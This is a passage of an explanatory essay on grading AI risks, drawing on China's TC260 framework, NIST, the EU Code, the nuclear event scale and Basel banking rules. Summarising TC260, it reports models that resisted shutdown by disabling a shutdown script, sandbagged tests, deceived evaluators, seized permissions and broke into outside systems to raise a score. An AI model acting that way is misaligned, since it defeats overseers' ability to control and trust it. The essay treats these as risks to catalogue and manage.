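A practical reason to separate catastrophic risks, wherever the line is drawn, is that a team working only on them can't spend its time on whichever failure raised this month's bill. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its safety goals. It hopes they will force progress on work that is hard to prioritise and may conflict with immediate commercial aims.

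According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code commits providers to assigning four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work of managing it, and checking independently that this work is sound. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing. If the purchasing company took the same approach, it would give order screening its own budget, as well as having different employees screen orders and cut the computing bill, as suggested earlier.

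A protected budget can still be too small. To know when to call each other, separate teams would need something like the links between nuisances and severe hazards described earlier.

The purchasing company would have to arrange all this for itself, because the Code applies to the developer of its agent's model. The developer might have a well-funded team studying chemical weapons while nobody at the purchasing company is responsible for asking why a customer wants the precursors.

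## Can one catalogue hold both if it grades them?

Separate rules for catastrophic risk can leave no one responsible for a danger, as with the purchasing company's orders for precursor chemicals. A single catalogue could cover everything if each entry had a grade that determined the response. China is trying this for AI, and regulators have long graded nuclear accidents and bank losses.

### Hallucination beside deception in China's framework

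TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes an AI safety framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from using it, and wider effects on society.

Four of the inherent risks concern the model itself: hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, attacks such as malicious instructions, and behaviour that departs from what people expect. The last includes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside the list describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly in tests, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. Hallucination and deceiving evaluators each get a short paragraph, and nothing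 marks either as more serious than the other.

The framework has no entry for an ordinary inflated bill. TC260 lists malicious consumption of computing power in the same paragraph as model theft. The looping query would fit best under faults in an agent's reasoning and planning, a category that also covers an attacker taking over the agent's goal.

So far this is much like IBM's catalogue. The difference is that TC260 also wants organisations to grade risks and match their safeguards to the grade. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the first version, from 2024, had only the idea of grading AI systems. The second, from 2025, introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. It based them on three factors, which the third version keeps:

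- the application, meaning where and for what people use the system
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of its use.

A misread decimal comma that costs a shop $20 may black out cities if it happens in a control room, so the harm depends on the application. If a system only suggests an order, someone has a chance to notice the error before the order is placed, but not if the system places orders by itself. A fault in a system that 5,000 companies use can also do far more damage than the same fault in one company.

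The factors are less useful for distinguishing risks within a system. The looping query and the precursor purchase involve the same agent in the same company, so they get the same answer on all three factors. Although the second version called this grading risks, the factors mainly describe applications.

The grading was also tentative. The official announcement of the second version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, referred to "exploring" grading methods. Sheehan and Singer (2025) called the system high-level and a bit bureaucratic in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, and noted that its drafters wanted each industry's regulators to adapt it.

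The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework still has an appendix on grading principles. It puts more emphasis on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's state radio. The framework also gives AI agents and robots their own sections. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that an agent's actions on a computer can now affect the physical world.

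### One grade for the whole application

TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, grades each application as a whole. A company first identifies the risks of its application, then considers the setting and the level of intelligence, and assigns one of five grades.

Every organisation that builds or runs the application is rated on its ability to manage AI safety, and its rating must be at least as high as the application's grade. If the purchasing agent were graded four and the company running it were rated three, the company would have to improve or hand the job to someone else. The company must also retest the application every year. After a major incident, or a significant change in the application's setting, intelligence or scale, it must check whether the safety design still works and return to the planning stage if it doesn't.

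The second draft, a national standard that TC260 released for comment in July, adds the factors missing from the framework's three. According to China Briefing, a business advisory publication, a company identifies its risks from the application's setting, its level of intelligence and its task, such as generating text, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. The company then grades those risks by likelihood and severity, and the overall grade is the strictest level that applies.

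Suppose the company grades the looping query as low, the wrong ventilator filter as relatively serious and the precursor purchase as major. The purchasing agent's overall grade is then major. Adding 50 more nuisances wouldn't lower that grade, but each one would lower an average over all the entries.

However, the overall grade doesn't show which risk produced it. A new manager who saw only "major" might tighten the limit on retries and think the problem was solved. If the company later built good screening for precursor orders, it would need the individual grades to decide whether the agent now belonged at a lower level. The worksheet behind the overall grade is therefore more useful for setting priorities than the grade. Combining likelihood and severity into one level can also cause the ranking errors described for risk matrices.

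Taiwan more plainly separates identifying risks from assessing them. The digital ministry's (數位發展部) *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) provides one table of risk types for the first step and leaves assessment to a later one. Industry regulators must follow both steps when they write their own rules.

Neither China's framework nor a recommended national standard is binding. But Wen notes that regulators can measure companies against the framework, and China Briefing expects state-owned firms to ask for the standard in their tenders before any law requires it. The grades may be a poor guide to what officials will enforce. Sheehan and Singer ask how the Communist Party ranks the nearly 30 risks in the framework's second version, since China's binding AI rules have mainly been concerned with political content.

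### When NIST advises stopping

The most drastic response a grade could trigger is to stop using the system. When a system's risks are unacceptable, NIST's main AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present.

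People can usually tell whether severe harm is happening, but it is much harder to tell whether a catastrophic risk is "present", because a risk is a possibility and NIST doesn't set a minimum probability. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

Suppose an engineer at the purchasing company estimates a one in 10 million chance per year that the agent helps a customer commit mass murder. Two managers could make opposite decisions and both claim to be following NIST's advice. One reads "present" as "possible" and switches the agent off. By that reading, the company would also have to switch off any other system that could order chemicals, and few developers could release an advanced model at all. The other reads "present" as "likely" and keeps the agent running, and would have done so even if the chance were one in 1,000.

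Other industries avoid this problem by setting a numerical limit on risk. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, found that government agencies in safety-critical industries commonly define an acceptable level of risk, and developers must show that their products meet it. AI companies mostly set their own limits. If a regulator allowed a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 50 people, the engineer's estimate would be well within the limit.

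But the engineer couldn't defend that estimate. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that many emerging AI risks have little historical evidence behind them, and that a model's behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what it will do in use. They recommend making society less vulnerable and limiting how far harm can spread, instead of relying only on predictions.

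A stop rule based on something people can observe would be easier to apply. For instance, the company could suspend the agent's power to place orders if a test order for a listed precursor goes through without a person's approval. Two managers who disagreed about the probability of mass murder would still agree on the test result. They would also know to restore the agent's power once the screening catches the test orders. But the rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, so the company would still need NIST's broader advice for the rest.

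### From lost sources to Chernobyl

Nuclear regulators have graded trivial and disastrous events on one scale since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Severity rises roughly tenfold with each of its seven levels, so an event at level 7 is about a million times as severe as one at level 1. Events that don't matter for safety are rated level 0.

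| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Somebody loses a weak radioactive source |
| 3 | Serious incident | A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disables safety systems (1989) |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Two workers die after a chain reaction at Tokaimura, Japan (1999) |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | A reactor core partly melts at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania (1979) |
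| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) |

An assessor rates an event on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and how far the safeguards failed. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. The fire at Vandellòs released no radiation, but it reached level 3 because so little protection remained. A scale based only on injuries would have rated it zero, which could have falsely reassured managers, as the injury rate at Texas City reassured BP's. But an event that only weakens safeguards can't be rated above level 3, no matter how serious the accident it nearly caused.

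Tenfold steps would also suit a catalogue that runs from inflated bills to disasters. Suppose level 1 begins at $100 and each later level begins at ten times the one before. A $500 loss is then at level 1 and a $10 billion loss at level 9. The company can grade frequency in tenfold steps too, and add the two levels instead of multiplying them. Adding is correct because each level represents a factor of ten, and multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents.

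The risk matrix earlier ranked nuisance A, with 1,000 losses of $500 a year, above hazard B, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion. On the new scale, B is eight levels higher for severity and six levels lower for frequency, so it correctly ranks two levels above A. Two levels correspond to an expected loss 100 times as large, but B's is actually 20 times A's. The difference comes from rounding A's $500, which is halfway up level 1.

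Events are easier to grade on the nuclear scale than they would be in an AI catalogue, because nearly all of them concern one hazard, radiation, which physicists can measure. An AI catalogue has to cover deaths, stolen bank details and ruined elections, and no instrument measures all of them. It could use a separate tenfold scale for each kind of harm and give each event its highest grade, but somebody would have to decide how many deaths belong at the same level as a billion dollars.

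A severity scale also needs a top level high enough to separate the worst outcomes. Japanese regulators estimated in April 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. That would normally put the two accidents one level apart on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, but both are rated level 7 because there is no level 8. Similarly, if an AI risk scale ended at a million deaths, a disaster that killed a million people would get the same rating as human extinction.

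The IAEA warns against using the levels to compare safety between countries, partly because countries report minor events differently. Counts of AI incidents by grade would have the same problem.

### Clerical errors and ruined banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, puts typing errors and ruinous frauds in one taxonomy. The taxonomy covers operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Its seven classes include internal fraud, damage to physical assets, and "execution, delivery and process management", which covers data entry errors.

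As with AI, the class of a loss doesn't determine its size. Internal fraud covers both a clerk who fiddles expenses and Nick Leeson, a trader whose hidden losses reached £827 million in 1995 and destroyed the British bank Barings. Banks therefore record the amount of each loss, any money they recover and the cause, as well as the class. The Committee's current standard sets the cut-off for these records at 20,000 euros, so most petty errors are left out.

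Bank regulators also distinguish expected from unexpected loss. A bank can cover the expected loss through its prices and budget. The unexpected loss is how far losses in a very bad year could exceed that amount. The bank must hold capital, meaning funds from its owners, to absorb it.

A hypothetical bank's clerks make about 10,000 errors a year, which cost $200 each, for an expected loss of $2 million. If the errors are independent, their number varies from year to year by about 100, or $20,000. Even the worst year in 1,000 would cost only about $62,000 more than the average, so the losses are large but predictable.

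If the bank also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a fraud that costs $2 billion, the expected annual loss is again $2 million. The two risks need different treatment despite having the same average loss, because the bank can budget for its clerks but the fraud could ruin it.

From 2004 the Basel rules let sophisticated banks use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk. The models had to estimate the annual loss that a bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years. For the invented bank, that estimate depends almost entirely on the probability of the fraud.

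| Yearly chance of the fraud | Capital for unexpected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 900 | About $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,100 | Less than $100,000 |

If the fraud has a 1 in 900 chance of happening each year, capital set for the worst year in 1,000 has to cover it. If the chance is 1 in 1,100, the capital covers only a bad year for clerical errors. No bank has the centuries of records it would need to tell these two probabilities apart. Real models included losses of many sizes, so their results changed more gradually, but they had the same problem with the rarest and largest losses.

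The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models in 2016 and confirmed the decision in December 2017. It found them too complex, and it couldn't compare the results because banks' modelling practices differed so much. The replacement is a common formula, due from January 2023, though several countries adopted it later. The result depends mainly on the size of a bank's business, but the bank's average losses over the previous ten years can raise or lower it unless the national regulator excludes them from the calculation.

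The Committee dropped the models but kept the seven classes and the loss records. This suggests that a mixed catalogue can be useful even when nobody can calculate a reliable probability for its most serious entries. But under the formula that replaced the models, a bank may get no credit for making a rogue trade much less likely, because the formula doesn't measure that kind of improvement.

Holding capital is also a poor response to many AI risks. A bank with enough capital can survive a $2 billion fraud, but a reserve fund can't bring back people who died because an agent bought precursor chemicals. For entries like that, a large unexpected loss is a reason to prevent the event rather than hold reserves against it.

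### What each record needs

A mixed AI catalogue should have separate fields for cause and harm, as Gipiškis and colleagues proposed. Engineers can then search by cause to find remedies, and managers can search by harm to set priorities. Basel's records work similarly.

The catalogue should give each failure a range of severity and note what moves it from one end to the other. Even a hazard with a name as alarming as "loss of control over AI" has degrees. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* distinguishes "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. A catalogue that gave all three the top grade could not show a failure worsening from one to the next.

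贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, propose something close to such a record. Their "risk label cards" describe real incidents with language models in a standard format, which experts fill in with help from AI. The paper then grades the main types of risk as high, medium or low. The cards are a good model, but grading by type would give the flour order and the blackout the same grade.

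Reversibility needs its own field because the size of a harm doesn't always determine whether it can be undone. In the Australian government's table of consequences, the Digital Transformation Agency describes a minor problem with access to public services as "limited" and reversible. An official rating a limited but permanent harm would have to ignore half of that description. The record should also name who suffers the harm, since the owner of a computing budget may reasonably accept a loss for the company but not for its suppliers.

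The record also needs a rule for when to escalate a problem to someone with more authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading a company's own agents, shows why an average score is a bad trigger. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions and averages the results. An agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven averages 1.17, which looks safe. The final grade therefore also takes the highest score into account.

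A rule that escalates on any single high score can instead escalate too often. If each of the twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of a high score, 72% of agents would have at least one, and recipients would soon stop reading the escalations. Tying escalation to particular events, such as an agent running past its limit, is better.

Finally, the record needs a field for the links between nuisances and severe hazards described earlier.

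### "Redundant actions" as a graded record

IBM's entry on redundant actions could look like this with these fields. The publisher fills in one column for everybody, and the purchasing company fills in the other for its own agent. The figures are invented.

| Field | Publisher's entry | Purchasing company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent repeats an action without progress, because it plans badly, lacks information or meets unexpected conditions | The price database returns an error that the agent doesn't recognise |
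| Harm | Wasted computing and delay, plus whatever the repeated action does | A higher bill and slower searches |
| Usual severity | Under $10,000 | About $300 |
| Worst plausible severity | Several deaths if the agent controls drugs or machinery, or millions of dollars if it makes payments | $200,000, if it repeats a $5,000 order 40 times |
| Can anyone undo it? | Computing costs, yes. Payments, partly. Injuries, often not | Yes, because suppliers accept most returns |
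| Who is harmed? | The operator, other users of shared services, and sometimes patients or customers | The company, and other firms if the database slows down |
| Likelihood | Depends on the system | Nine years in ten, based on past bills |
| Possible sign of | An intruder, or an agent that people can't stop | The takeover, if the logs don't explain the bill |
| Escalate when | A limit fails, or the repeated action affects anyone outside the company | The agent makes a 21st attempt or places a duplicate order |
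| Response | Stop the agent and find out what it has done | The engineer on duty removes its access and calls the security team |
| Owner and review | For the user to decide | The computing budget manager, every year and whenever the agent gains new powers |

In most years the budget manager would see a loss of about $300 in this record and take no further action. Suppose instead that the agent gets stuck while ordering ventilator filters and buys 40 batches in an afternoon. The company can return them and lose very little, but the supplier may have run out in the meantime, so a hospital that needs filters can't get any. The duplicate order triggers the escalation rule even though the computing bill has hardly changed, and the security team can cancel the orders before the hospital runs short.

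The same fields would work for IBM's entry on misaligned actions. Readers could then sort the catalogue for their own purposes, and the publisher wouldn't have to choose one order for all of them. Someone planning next month's budget could sort by usual severity and likelihood, which would bring redundant actions near the top. Someone deciding what the agent may do without permission could sort by worst plausible severity, which would put misaligned actions well above redundant ones.

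The two columns also answer the objection that a publisher can't grade a risk without knowing where people will use the system. A small firm that leaves its own column blank still learns from the other column that a stuck agent can kill someone if it controls medication.

### The price of grading

People will disagree about grades even for the same event. Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally put Fukushima at level 4 the day after the earthquake, then raised it to level 5 within a week and to level 7 after a month. Much of the radiation had escaped in the first days, so the later changes largely reflected better estimates. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, the first grade was too low by a factor of about 1,000. An AI company would have even less evidence, because it would have to grade events that haven't happened.

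Many of these disputes aren't worth settling. Two engineers who disagree about whether a loop will cost $900 or $1,100 may choose different levels, but they would fix the loop the same way. They should spend their time on disagreements that would change who handles the problem or whether the agent keeps running.

Grading also gives companies a reason to aim for a low grade. China Briefing advises companies to design their products around a target level, because changing a live product costs far more. This can make a system safer, for example if a company adds human approval to get a lower grade. But a company might describe its agent as "supporting decisions" when staff approve every order without looking. Someone who doesn't profit from the agent should check the low grades, starting with entries whose worst case is severe.

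False precision is harder to guard against. "Level 1" for the looping query comes from years of bills, while "level 9" for a catastrophe may come from one afternoon's discussion, yet the two look equally reliable in a spreadsheet. Régis and her co-authors distinguish risk from uncertainty because people often can't reliably estimate the likelihood or severity of a new AI hazard. Each grade should come with its evidence, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. The company would then need a rule for unknowns, such as continuing to require a person's approval until somebody has tested the agent, because otherwise people could use "unknown" to avoid grading a hazard.

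At five minutes per field, completing all eleven fields for the 1,725 risks in the MIT repository would take one person about 1,580 hours, or nearly 40 working weeks. Five minutes is also far too little for a careful estimate of a catastrophe. At the same rate, a company with 40 entries would need about 37 hours, plus a review every year.

The company can save much of that time by keeping short records for simple nuisances. If an agent writes the same report twice and nobody can describe how that could lead to severe harm, the record needs only a cause, a usual cost and an owner. The company can spend the hours saved on entries such as the precursor purchase, where somebody has to call the supplier, read the law on controlled chemicals and find out who the customers are.
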